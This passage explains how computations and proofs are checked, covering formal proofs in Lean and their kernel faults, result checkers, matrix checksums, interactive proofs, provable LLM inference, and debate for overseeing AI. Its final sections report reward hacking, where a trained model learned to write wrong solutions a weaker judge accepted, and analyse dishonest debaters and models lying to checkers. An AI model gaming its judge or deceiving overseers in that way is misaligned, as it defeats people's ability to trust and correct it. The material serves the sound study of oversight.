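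Mathematicians, by contrast, came to proof assistants because some proofs had become too long for referees to check. In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998. He had reduced the problem to several thousand possible patterns of neighbouring spheres, and his programs ruled out each one that could have given a denser packing. The proof had about 300 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data.

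The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees. After several years, they reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not certify the computer calculations and had no energy left to continue. They had found no serious mistake, but like a clerk given ENIAC's output, they could not recheck the machine's work by hand. The journal published the proof anyway in 2005.

Hales had meanwhile started a project to write a formal proof, which he and his collaborators finished in 2014. They first reorganised the argument and published a list of errors in the original, none of which invalidated the proof. HOL Light checked most of the formal proof, including nearly a thousand inequalities proved with interval arithmetic. Checking the inequalities took about 5,000 processor-hours. Another proof assistant, Isabelle, checked the list of patterns, and the team entered its result in HOL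 Light as an assumption. Readers still have to check that the statement proved in Isabelle matches the one assumed in HOL Light, but they no longer need to read Hales's programs.

### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a proof assistant, with no paper to explain it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Studying the code at one line a minute would take about 140 working years.

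A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities behind Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. The certificate answers four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had asked the week before in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

The first is whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib's definition takes one line. In ordinary notation, it reads:

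If ζ(s) = 0, s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The zeta function is infinite at s = 1, but a Lean function must return some value everywhere, so the definition excludes that point. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis more than a year before anyone had a proof, and experts had carefully reviewed Mathlib's version. Few specifications have stronger evidence that they are correct.

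The second question is whether the code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file of raw proof steps. The third is whether it proves the intended statement rather than one that looks similar. Volunteers wrote a short file containing only the statement and Mathlib's definitions, and two separately written programs confirmed that the proof matched it. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) also found that every Mathlib file used was identical to the official one, so nobody had changed a definition.

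The last question is whether the proof is valid. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did several other checkers:

| Checker | Origin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel | Official, in C++ | Accepted all 175,187 files |
| nanoda | Written independently in Rust by Chris Bailey | Accepted in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| lean4lean | Written by Mario Carneiro, modelled closely on the official kernel | Accepted all files, five of them after Sutherland raised a step limit |
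| con-leche | Written in Lean by Claude under Joachim Breitner's supervision, with a formal proof that it is sound | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that his own checks at the University of Waterloo gave the same result. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, roughly 1/220 the length of the earlier proof. Rubinstein checked this version the next day with the six kernels now supplied with Lean, and all six accepted it. A person reading one line a minute could finish it in about eight months.

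The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has been better checked than those of most published theorems, but for now it is much less well understood. With help from three AI models, Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide to it in the usual style of number theory. The guide still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it takes from the Lean code without fully proving them.

A few weeks earlier, in October, OpenAI had released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. None of the three came with Lean code, which would have let a kernel check the proof and reject the faulty step, however convincing the surrounding text.

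Lean code does not guarantee that a paper's main theorem has been machine-checked, either. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, Buzzard found about 38 whose code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code proved more, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that it proved the main result.

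A complete Lean proof may also differ from the written one. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that the Lean proof for OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the paper's argument. An AI translating a faulty argument into Lean can repair or replace it until Lean accepts the result. The theorem is still true if the formal statement is right, but people who want to learn from the written proof can't assume that the kernel has checked that proof.

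### Axioms and kernels

Every proof starts from axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. A careless or dishonest author could add a false one, or leave a gap with the placeholder `sorry`. Lean can list everything a theorem depends on, and for the Riemann hypothesis the list contains only Lean's three standard axioms. One of them is the axiom of choice, which most mathematicians use freely.

The kernel is itself a program and can have faults. In the summer of 2026, people found several in Lean's kernel. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and a correction came out on 22 July (Lean, 2026). Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted the disproof even though it was invalid.

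*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains how the bug in Lean's kernel arose. Lean users can define new data types, and a definition may include a parameter that nothing else in it uses. When one such type was nested inside another, the kernel dropped the unused parameter without checking it, so a meaningless expression there could go undetected. That expression could be used to prove a falsehood, from which any statement follows. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, and his colleagues had a correction ready within an hour of receiving a report that isolated the fault.

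More worryingly, nanoda, the independent checker, also accepted the disproof. It did not have the official kernel's fault, but the week-old copy in use had a different one, which let the meaningless expression through. Lean4lean did share the kernel's fault, because that part of it was a direct copy. Two unrelated faults are unlikely to coincide by accident, but someone who knows about both can write a proof that exploits them together. Separately written checkers therefore protect better against honest mistakes than against an author who is trying to cheat.

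Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, drew a harsher conclusion on his blog, Machine Logic. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and that he would rather have a smaller kernel. Systems in the HOL family, such as HOL Light, build new data types from a few basic rules, so a mistake in the code that builds them cannot create a false theorem. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system specialised in security had found more faults in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This answers Paulson's point about independent checkers, though only with faults found by deliberate search. His case for small kernels still seems sound, and de Moura's colleagues are now working on simpler ones.

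Breitner, who works on Lean, wrote in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had never seen an AI agent try to exploit such a fault unless somebody had asked it to. He still thought the real remedy was a checker that had itself been proved correct. One such checker, con-leche, has a proof that its method cannot accept a proof of a false statement if set theory is consistent. The proof covers Lean's logic as well as the program.

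The checking is partly circular. Claude found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and also wrote con-leche and the proof that con-leche is sound. Lean's official kernel, whose faults had prompted the work, checked the soundness proof. But a false result would also have had to pass nanoda, which Claude did not write and whose known fault was corrected in July.

### Compilers and chips

A correct kernel can still give wrong answers if there is a fault in its supporting code or in the compiler that turns it into machine instructions. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows a few meaningless lines that Lean marked as a checked proof. The fault was outside the kernel, in a routine for extracting part of a text, and it affected every stable version up to and including 4.33.1, which Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. Such faults are one reason to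 export a proof and check it with programs written in other languages.

Lean now comes with a tool for checking exported proofs. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura describes con-ron, a Rust translation of con-leche that has been proved to follow the same method. Lean's compiler and Rust's are unlikely to have the same fault, so a proof that passes both checkers is fairly safe from compiler errors. Exporting also guards against sabotage. Lean code can run commands while it compiles and might interfere with the kernel, but the exported file contains only proof steps.

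Defective processors are a smaller worry. So many people checked the Riemann proof on their own machines that a fault in one would have stood out, and a random error is much more likely to make a valid proof fail the check than to make an invalid one pass.

Size may become a bigger problem. De Moura mentions one Lean project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and says the current way of running external checkers will not handle them.

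### Definitions that nobody has read

Even with all of these checks, people still have to judge whether the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Buzzard gives a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This version is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the statement because it is well formed, so the mistake is discovered only when someone tries to prove it.

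An expert can spot this in seconds, but not every statement is so short. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof filled thousands of journal pages. Its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully. He considers the fact that Axiom's system proved the statement by far the best evidence that it is right.

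A machine-checked proof is reasonable evidence that a theorem's definitions are correct, because a mistake in a definition often makes the theorem false, and then no valid proof exists. It does not reveal mistakes that make the theorem easier to prove. If someone typed "n ≥ 3 and n ≤ 2" as the condition in Fermat's Last Theorem, no number would satisfy it, so the theorem would be vacuously true and every kernel would accept a proof a few lines long.

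## Checking the answer instead of the program

A machine-checked proof of a divider covers every pair of numbers, but experts need a long time to write one. Someone who needs only one quotient can multiply it by the divisor and check whether the result matches the dividend. Andrew Schulman, who introduced Coe's article on the Pentium, tried this on a cheap eight-digit calculator. It gave 1.3338204 for 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727, and multiplying back gave 4,195,834.8, which is 0.2 too small. Rounding can cause an error of that size, since half a unit in the quotient's last digit becomes 0.16 after the multiplication, and rounding the product can add another 0.05. On a faulty Pentium the difference is 256, which is too large to come from rounding.

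A result checker tests a single answer without relying on the program that produced it. It is useful when checking an answer takes less work than computing it. For example, a quotient can be checked by multiplication, which most processors do several times faster than division. The difference is much larger for some problems. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Cole factored 2⁶⁷ − 1, which reportedly took him three years of Sundays. Anyone could check his two factors by multiplying them, in well under a day.

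### One random vector

In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, published a fast check for the product of two matrices. Multiplying two n × n matrices A and B in the usual way takes n³ multiplications. To test a claimed product C, the checker picks a vector r of n random zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the outcome with C times r. If C = AB, the two must agree. The test requires three products of a matrix and a vector, each taking n² multiplications. For n = 10,000, that is 300 million multiplications, compared with a trillion for the full product.

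Here is a small example, with semicolons between rows:

A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8), claimed C = (19 22; 43 51)

The last entry of C should be 50. There are four possible vectors:

| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Error found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Yes |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Yes |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | No |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |

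A random vector therefore misses this error half the time. The chance that 20 independent vectors all miss it is 1 in 2²⁰, or less than one in a million. For n = 10,000, 20 trials take about 1/170 of the work of computing the full product.

No wrong product has a better chance than one half of passing a trial. To prove this, let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d, say in row i and column j. Entry i of Dr is then

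d × rⱼ + s

where s depends only on the other entries of r. Fix those entries. If rⱼ is 0, the result is s, and if rⱼ is 1, it is s + d. These two numbers differ, so at most one of them is zero. All the possible vectors fall into pairs like this, and at least one vector in each pair exposes the error.

This guarantee is stronger than the 3/N rule for random tests, which holds only if the test inputs resemble those in real use. The probability in Freivalds' test comes from the checker's own coin flips, so the guarantee holds for any matrices and any cause of error. But the flips have to stay secret until the answer is final. A cheat who knew that the checker always used (1, 1) could put 42 and 51 in the bottom row, which are both wrong but still add up to 93.

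Any check has to cover the whole answer. Turmon, Granat and colleagues point out in *Tests and Tolerances for High-Performance Software-Implemented Fault Detection* that this takes about n² operations for an n × n matrix, so checking has no benefit for calculations that take about as many operations themselves, such as adding up the entries. Repeating those calculations is simpler and more informative.

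### Programs that check and correct other programs

In the late 1980s Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan turned such tests into a general theory. Their program checker takes a program P and an input x, and may also run P on other inputs. It must meet two conditions:

1. If P is right on every input, the checker accepts, except with a small probability.
2. If P(x) is wrong, the checker reports a fault, except with a small probability.

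If P(x) is right but P is wrong somewhere else, the checker may do either.

Blum and Kannan also wanted the checker to be much faster than any known program for the problem. Such a checker adds little to the total running time. It also cannot redo the calculation, so it has to use a different method and is less likely to repeat the program's mistake.

Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld then showed how to get right answers out of a program that is sometimes wrong. Their simplest case is a linear function, for which f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). To find f(x), pick r at random, run the program on x + r and on r, and subtract:

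f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

Suppose a program should return the last two digits of 7x, for x from 0 to 99, but returns 85 instead of 84 when x is 12. A user can recover the right answer by picking a random r from 0 to 99, running the program on 12 + r and on r, and subtracting the second result from the first. Sums and differences also keep only their last two digits. If r is 30, the program returns 94 for 42 and 10 for 30, and 94 − 10 = 84. Only r = 0 and r = 12 use the faulty result, so a random r works 98% of the time. Taking the majority answer from three tries raises this to 99.9%.

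That last figure assumes that the three tries fail independently. They do if the program always gives the same output for the same input, because the corrector chooses each r independently. The same assumption repeatedly proved false for separately written programs.

Self-correction does not help if the program is wrong on most inputs. A program that returned 8x instead of 7x would satisfy the equation, so the corrector would also return 8x. Somebody has to test the program beforehand to establish that it is usually right.

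A checker therefore needs a relation between the input and the answer that takes less work to test than the answer takes to find, while a self-corrector needs a way to compute the answer for any input from the answers for random inputs. Matrix multiplication meets both requirements, but weather forecasting doesn't obviously meet either. A checker could at least test whether the simulated air in a forecast conserves its mass.

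Vainstein and Jones (2006), in *Checking Computation of Numerical Functions by the Use of Functional Equations*, looked for relations between a function's values at evenly spaced points. For f(x) = x², one such relation is

f(x + 2a) − 2f(x + a) + f(x) = 2a²

This is the table makers' second difference again, and a program that returned (x + 1)² would pass the check. Other functions, including the logarithm, have no exact relation of this kind.

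### Checkers built into chips

In *Reflections on the Pentium division bug*, Blum and Wasserman (1996) proposed building checkers and correctors permanently into hardware and software. The ones they specified for multiplication and division would work with any arithmetic processor and repair wrong results whatever the cause, at any time in the chip's life. The Pentium workaround was already a simple corrector, since it made the chip perform a different division with the same answer.

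Wasserman and Blum's *Software reliability via run-time result-checking* adapted the idea to programs that must respond quickly. It suggested that a checker prepare its random numbers in advance and store them. Suppose a program multiplies the same n × n matrix A by a new vector x every millisecond. The checker can choose a random vector r and calculate rA once, overnight. Each result y should satisfy r · y = (rA) · x, which takes only 2n multiplications to test.

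Chip makers did not widely adopt the plan, probably because a built-in checker uses space and power on every chip and adds work to every operation, whereas a manufacturer pays for a proof only once. Intel and AMD chose proofs instead. Rounding also complicates the check, because multiplying even a correctly rounded quotient by the divisor rarely gives exactly the dividend.

Residue checking, an older hardware check, needs only a small circuit. It is an electronic version of casting out nines, and in November 1988 IBM applied for a patent on using it for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots. The Pentium's errors arose when a number wrapped around and so changed by a power of 2. No odd number above 1 divides a power of 2, so comparing remainders on division by 15, for example, would probably have caught most of the errors.

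The argument for built-in checkers seems stronger now than it was in 1996. Proving a chip's design correct does not rule out defects or wear in individual chips, and companies with very large numbers of processors now regularly find chips with these faults.

### Checksums for matrices

Matrix calculations are where answer checking has probably had the most practical use. In 1984 Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham described a method, now called algorithm-based fault tolerance, that makes a matrix product carry its own checksums. Before multiplying, the program adds a row to A containing its column sums, and a column to B containing its row sums. In the earlier example, the new row is (4, 6) and the new column is (11, 15). Multiplying the enlarged matrices gives the product with its row and column sums attached. Here a fault has changed the 50 to 51:

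| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Row checksum | Actual row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | 51 | 93 | 94 |
| Column checksum | 62 | 72 | 134 | |
| Actual column sum | 62 | 73 | | |

The sums of row 2 and column 2 are both 1 too large, so the error must be where they cross, and the program can subtract 1 there to correct it. For n × n matrices, the extra row and column add about 2/n to the work, or 0.2% for n = 1,000.

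Checking the row sums amounts to Freivalds' test with the fixed vector (1, 1, …, 1) instead of a random one. Fixing the vector loses the guarantee against every possible error, but a random fault is unlikely to produce errors that cancel along both rows and columns.

If the sums use whole numbers, any mismatch between them reveals a fault, but floating-point sums almost never match exactly because of rounding. The program therefore needs a threshold for how large a mismatch to accept. If the threshold is too low, rounding sets off false alarms, and if it is too high, real faults go undetected.

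Turmon and colleagues, at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, faced this problem when NASA wanted to send ordinary commercial processors into space, where radiation can flip bits. Their test for a product P multiplies both sides by a vector w and reports a fault if

‖Pw − ABw‖ ÷ (‖A‖ ‖B‖ ‖w‖) > τu

As before, the double bars mean size and u is the unit roundoff. The user sets τ. Dividing by the sizes of the matrices lets one value of τ work for many inputs.

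Error analysis gives a safe value of about n for τ, but like other worst-case bounds, this is usually far too large. For n = 1,000 in double precision, the worst-case threshold is about 10⁻¹³, while the square-root rule of thumb gives about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. A fault that causes a difference of 10⁻¹⁴ would be detected only with the smaller threshold. Turmon and colleagues therefore based their thresholds on typical errors and measured how often each setting caused a false alarm or missed a fault.

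The choice of w matters too. A vector of ones works for most matrix calculations but badly for Fourier transforms, which split a signal into frequencies. The transform of a constant signal is zero at all but one frequency, so a check that uses ones ignores most of the data, and random weights worked far better.

Some small faults will always be indistinguishable from rounding error. These faults are often tolerable, because they usually do no more harm than the rounding itself. But a later ill-conditioned calculation can magnify either the fault or the rounding error.

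### Questioning a stronger machine

Checkers deal with programs that are wrong by accident, but interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, also work against someone who lies. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover with unlimited power, who wants the verifier to accept some claim. A good protocol has completeness, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and soundness, meaning that no prover can convince the verifier of a false one, except with a small probability.

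*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing Utilizing Low-degree Polynomials* (Wang, 2025) describes one of the first examples, about the remainders of squares. When a square that is not a multiple of 7 is divided by 7, the remainder is always 1, 2 or 4. Suppose the prover claims that 3 is never such a remainder. The verifier secretly picks a number r from 1 to 6 and flips a coin. If it lands heads, she sends the remainder of r², and if it lands tails, she sends the remainder of 3r². The first is always 1, 2 or 4, and the second is always 3, 5 or 6, so the prover can tell her how the coin landed.

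If he makes the same claim about 2, which is false, he can only guess, because r² and 2r² both leave remainders of 1, 2 and 4 equally often. His chance of guessing 20 coin flips correctly is less than one in a million. With 7, the verifier could list the squares herself. She could not do that for a number with hundreds of digits, but the protocol still works there.

The sum-check protocol of 1990 applies this kind of questioning to long calculations. Suppose a prover claims that

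g(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy

adds up to 12 over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1. The true total is 11.

1. The verifier asks for the sum over y, as a formula in x. The true formula is 2 + 7x, and its values at 0 and 1 add up to 11. To defend 12, the prover has to send a different one, such as 2 + 8x.
2. The verifier picks a random x from 0 to 100, say 5. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the false formula is almost certainly wrong there too. It gives 42, and the correct value is 37.
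3. The prover now has to defend 42 with a formula in y alone. The true one, 11 + 15y, gives only 37 when y is 0 and 1, so he must lie again.
4. The verifier picks a random y, calculates g(5, y) herself and compares it with his formula.

A cheating prover succeeds only if a random choice lands where a false line crosses the true one, which has a probability of at most 2 in 101. Real systems make this far less likely by choosing from billions of numbers. With 30 variables instead of two, the sum has about a billion terms, but the verifier needs only 30 rounds and one value of g.

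In 2008 Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum used sum-check to verify whole computations. Their protocol, GKR, turns a claim about the output into a claim about the previous layer of operations, and repeats this layer by layer back to the input, which the verifier knows. Modern systems usually replace the verifier's random choices with a hash, a scrambled summary of everything the prover has sent so far, so the prover can publish a single proof for anyone to check later.

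### Proving which model wrote a reply

People who use a language model over the internet cannot see which model answered. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the examples of a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model and an attacker who tampers with the reply. With its system, FlashProve, a provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which fixes the weights without revealing them. The provider then supplies a cryptographic proof that the committed model produced a given reply.

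Such proofs have become practical for large models only recently, and they still take a lot of computation. The table's figures for FlashProve come from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026), those for Sable from *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), and those for Sampled Layerwise Proofs from *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026).

| System | Model | Cost of proving | Time to check |
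|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4, 400 billion parameters | 72–94 times ordinary serving, per processor | 17–21 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 41–50 times computing the same tokens | 19 seconds |
| Sampled Layerwise Proofs | Llama 2, 70 billion | 1,259 seconds for 5 of 163 pieces | 46 seconds |

Sable's proof for a 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents, which is affordable for an occasional audit but not for every message.

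The proofs also cover less than a user might assume. According to Solberg, who built the rival system Sable, FlashProve by default proves only one token per proof and does not show whether the provider cut a reply short. Sable covers the whole reply but does not hide the weights, so it suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve's designers proved its protocol sound in Lean, but according to Pogorelec, they do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match.

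All three systems prove statements about an integer version of the model, because floating-point results can change with the order of additions. The provider has to serve that version, which behaves slightly differently from the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 had the same most probable next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a test text. But for two related models, scores on standard knowledge and mathematics tests stayed within 2 percentage points of the originals' scores.

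Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, checks random samples of the ordinary floating-point calculation instead of using the integer version. Each sample must match a reference to within a rounding tolerance, so the threshold problem returns. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and always pass. Song argues that realistic cheating, such as substituting a smaller model, makes most of the computation wrong. Lowering the share that a provider could skip to 10% would make the proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

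Sampling has a similar weakness in Lim and Yong's system. In their test with the 70-billion-parameter model, an audit had a 3 in 161 chance of selecting a single bad piece, so an auditor would need 160 separate audits to have a 95% chance of catching it. If the provider's own messages determine the sample, he can also fabricate a result, see which pieces the hash selects, and try again until it misses the bad one. On a small model, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. Someone else can prevent this by supplying the random numbers after the provider has committed to his results.

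*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) adapts Freivalds's test to text generation, which consists mostly of multiplying matrices by single vectors. The original test saves no time there, because multiplying r by the matrix takes as long as the calculation being checked. A vector r with only a few nonzero entries would be faster, but if it covered 40 rows out of 8,000, it would miss an error in a single row 99.5% of the time. *Maverick* therefore first applies an error-correcting code, which spreads each error over many positions, and encodes the matrices in advance.

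In their system, the server does the large multiplications with almost no extra work, and the user's computer checks them and does the rest. A laptop that could not run Llama 4 on its own produced 7 to 15 checked tokens a second. The method needs far less computation than a cryptographic proof, but it requires public weights and sends a lot of data over the network.

None of these systems shows that a reply is true. Suppose someone asks a model to multiply the two matrices in the first example, and it wrongly writes 51 in the last entry. The provider can still supply a valid proof, because the committed model did write 51. Multiplying by (1, 1) would expose the mistake, no matter which model had made it.

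## AI outputs that people cannot verify

Multiplying by a random vector can reveal an error in a matrix product because the correct product is exactly defined. Many things people ask AI systems for have no such definition. For example, a lawyer who asks a language model whether a court would enforce a clause has no similar calculation for checking the answer.

### How much of a specification exists

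AI outputs differ in how far anyone can say in advance what a correct one would be:

| Output | What defines a correct answer | Checks from numerical computing that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The formal statement and the rules of logic | Proof kernels, separately written checkers |
| Matrix product, factorisation, solution of equations | An equation the answer must satisfy | Residuals, random-vector tests, interval bounds |
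| Computer code | Tests and descriptions that cover part of what users want | Test suites, relations between outputs, separately written versions, proofs of selected properties |
| Research judgment, legal reading, advice | Nothing that people have written down and agreed on | Comparison with other opinions, trials on old cases with known outcomes |

The line between outputs people can verify and outputs they cannot is blurred. A sorting program has a complete specification (the same items, in order), while a company's website has little more than its owner's wishes. Even in a legal opinion, anyone can check some things, such as whether the cited cases exist.

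Some methods work for any output, whether a matrix or a legal opinion, because they test the machine instead of the answer. Repeating a calculation on another chip can reveal a hardware fault, and a cryptographic proof can show which model produced a reply. Neither method shows whether a court would agree with a legal opinion. To judge that, people mainly rely on votes among language models and on past cases. The votes are weaker evidence than they seem because the models tend to make the same mistakes, and past cases help only if new ones resemble them.

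*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks the available evidence for an AI system's research results, with proof assistants at the top, followed by software tests and physical experiments, then human judgment, and finally a model's own opinion. The paper examines 24 systems that automate some or all of the research process. Of these, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. Only 38% reported any method of checking that their results were new.

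### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using debate to oversee AI systems on questions that people cannot settle alone. Two equally capable models defend different answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or a model, picks the winner. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than defending one.

Debate can reduce the work a judge must do to check a long sum. Suppose model A gives the total of 1,024 numbers, model B says the total is wrong, and the judge has time to look up only one of the numbers. The judge asks A for the totals of the two halves, which must add up to A's overall total. B picks the half whose total it says is wrong, and the judge asks A to split that half again. After ten rounds, the dispute is about a single number, which the judge looks up. Whenever A splits a false total, at least one of the two new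 totals must also be false, so B can follow the error down to a false number. If A's original total was true, A can give true totals throughout, and B ends up disputing a correct number.

In theory, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only a short computation can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A single prover can convince a judge of the same range of claims with methods like the sum-check protocol, but those methods need the whole computation written out as formulas. Debate also works when the computation consults an oracle, a source of answers whose inner workings nobody can see. The oracle could stand for a human expert or a database. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) reports that the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute considers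 this property essential.

The guarantee depends on B being truthful and as capable as A. If B points to a correct half, the false total goes undetected. If both models make the same mistake, they agree on the false total and there is no debate. Chen and colleagues doubt that anyone can count on having a truthful debater, since people usually check outputs because they don't know which models to trust.

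In 2020 Beth Barnes described the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater presents a flawed argument and the honest debater can't find the flaw. With the sum, B can add up each half and see which total is wrong. But if A presents an argument with 1,024 steps, one of them false, B might be able to tell that the conclusion is wrong but not which step fails. B would then have to guess which half to dispute ten times in a row, with about a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the false step. Researchers have since proposed versions of debate designed to reduce this problem.

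In early experiments, short debates about a text did not help judges. In later ones, judges did better with debate than with a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model instead argued for one statement and answered questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within what chance could produce.

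An accuracy of 57.6% is still poor, since guessing would give 50%. Part of the gain came from a low starting point, because about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Weighted votes among several people did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. That is a real improvement, but it is not accurate enough to rely on for an important decision.

Model judges did not consistently benefit from debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although chance could explain the fall. In panels of one type of model, a lone correct judge gave in more often than a lone incorrect one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers a partial explanation: a critic helps a weak judge only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution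 for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that the models cooperate instead, narrowing their disagreement to small points that a weak judge can check.

Debate may be more useful for training models than for settling single questions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge whose verdicts set its reward. Without debate, the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, because the model was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, which researchers call reward hacking. With debate, the same model also played a critic, earning reward for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong.

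With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it. Training directly on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic recovered about 45% of the possible gain. Accuracy also stayed near its peak afterward, which matters more because on tasks with no answer key, nobody can see when accuracy starts to fall and training should stop.

### One model and a sample of its answers

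Two protocols from 2026 do not require a truthful debater. They cannot work for every computation, because a single expert answer can sometimes decide the result. Suppose a program asks an expert 10,000 yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of yeses is odd. One false answer reverses the result, so a checker would have to repeat nearly all the questions.

Chen and colleagues therefore restrict themselves mainly to robust computations. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Suppose a model reads a company's records, answers 10,000 small questions that an expert could also answer, and reports a pattern of violations if more than half the answers are yes. If 3,000 of the correct answers are yes, changing 2,000 answers can raise that number to at most 5,000, which is not more than half, so the computation is 0.2-robust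 on these records.

To report a violation falsely, the model would have to list more than 2,000 wrong answers. A checker who picks one at random and asks the expert the same question has at least a 20% chance of catching a wrong one. In general, the chance that k random checks miss every wrong answer is at most

(1 − ε)ᵏ ≤ e^(−εk)

The chance of missing the deception is about 37% with k = 1/ε checks and about 5% with k = 3/ε. The second figure follows from the 3/N rule for random tests, solved for the number of tests instead of the failure rate. In the example, 14 checks reduce the chance to 4.4%, and would do so even with 10 million questions.

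Besides sampling the listed answers, the checker must verify that the conclusion follows from them. Once the answers are fixed, deriving the conclusion is an ordinary computation with a specification, so methods like sum-check can prove it was done correctly. The model must also be unable to change its list after learning which answers the checker will sample, so Chen and colleagues make it send checksums of the list beforehand. Another of their protocols needs only one question to the oracle, but it requires the oracle to have a simple algebraic form, which human judgment presumably lacks.

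Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, reduce the work of checking by using the checker's control over the computer that runs the model. Once the model has fixed its list, the checker saves a snapshot of it, asks for answer 17, then restores the snapshot before asking for answer 4,203, and so on. Because the model has no memory of the other questions, its reply to one can't depend on them. This guarantee fails if the model can store information outside the snapshot and read it later.

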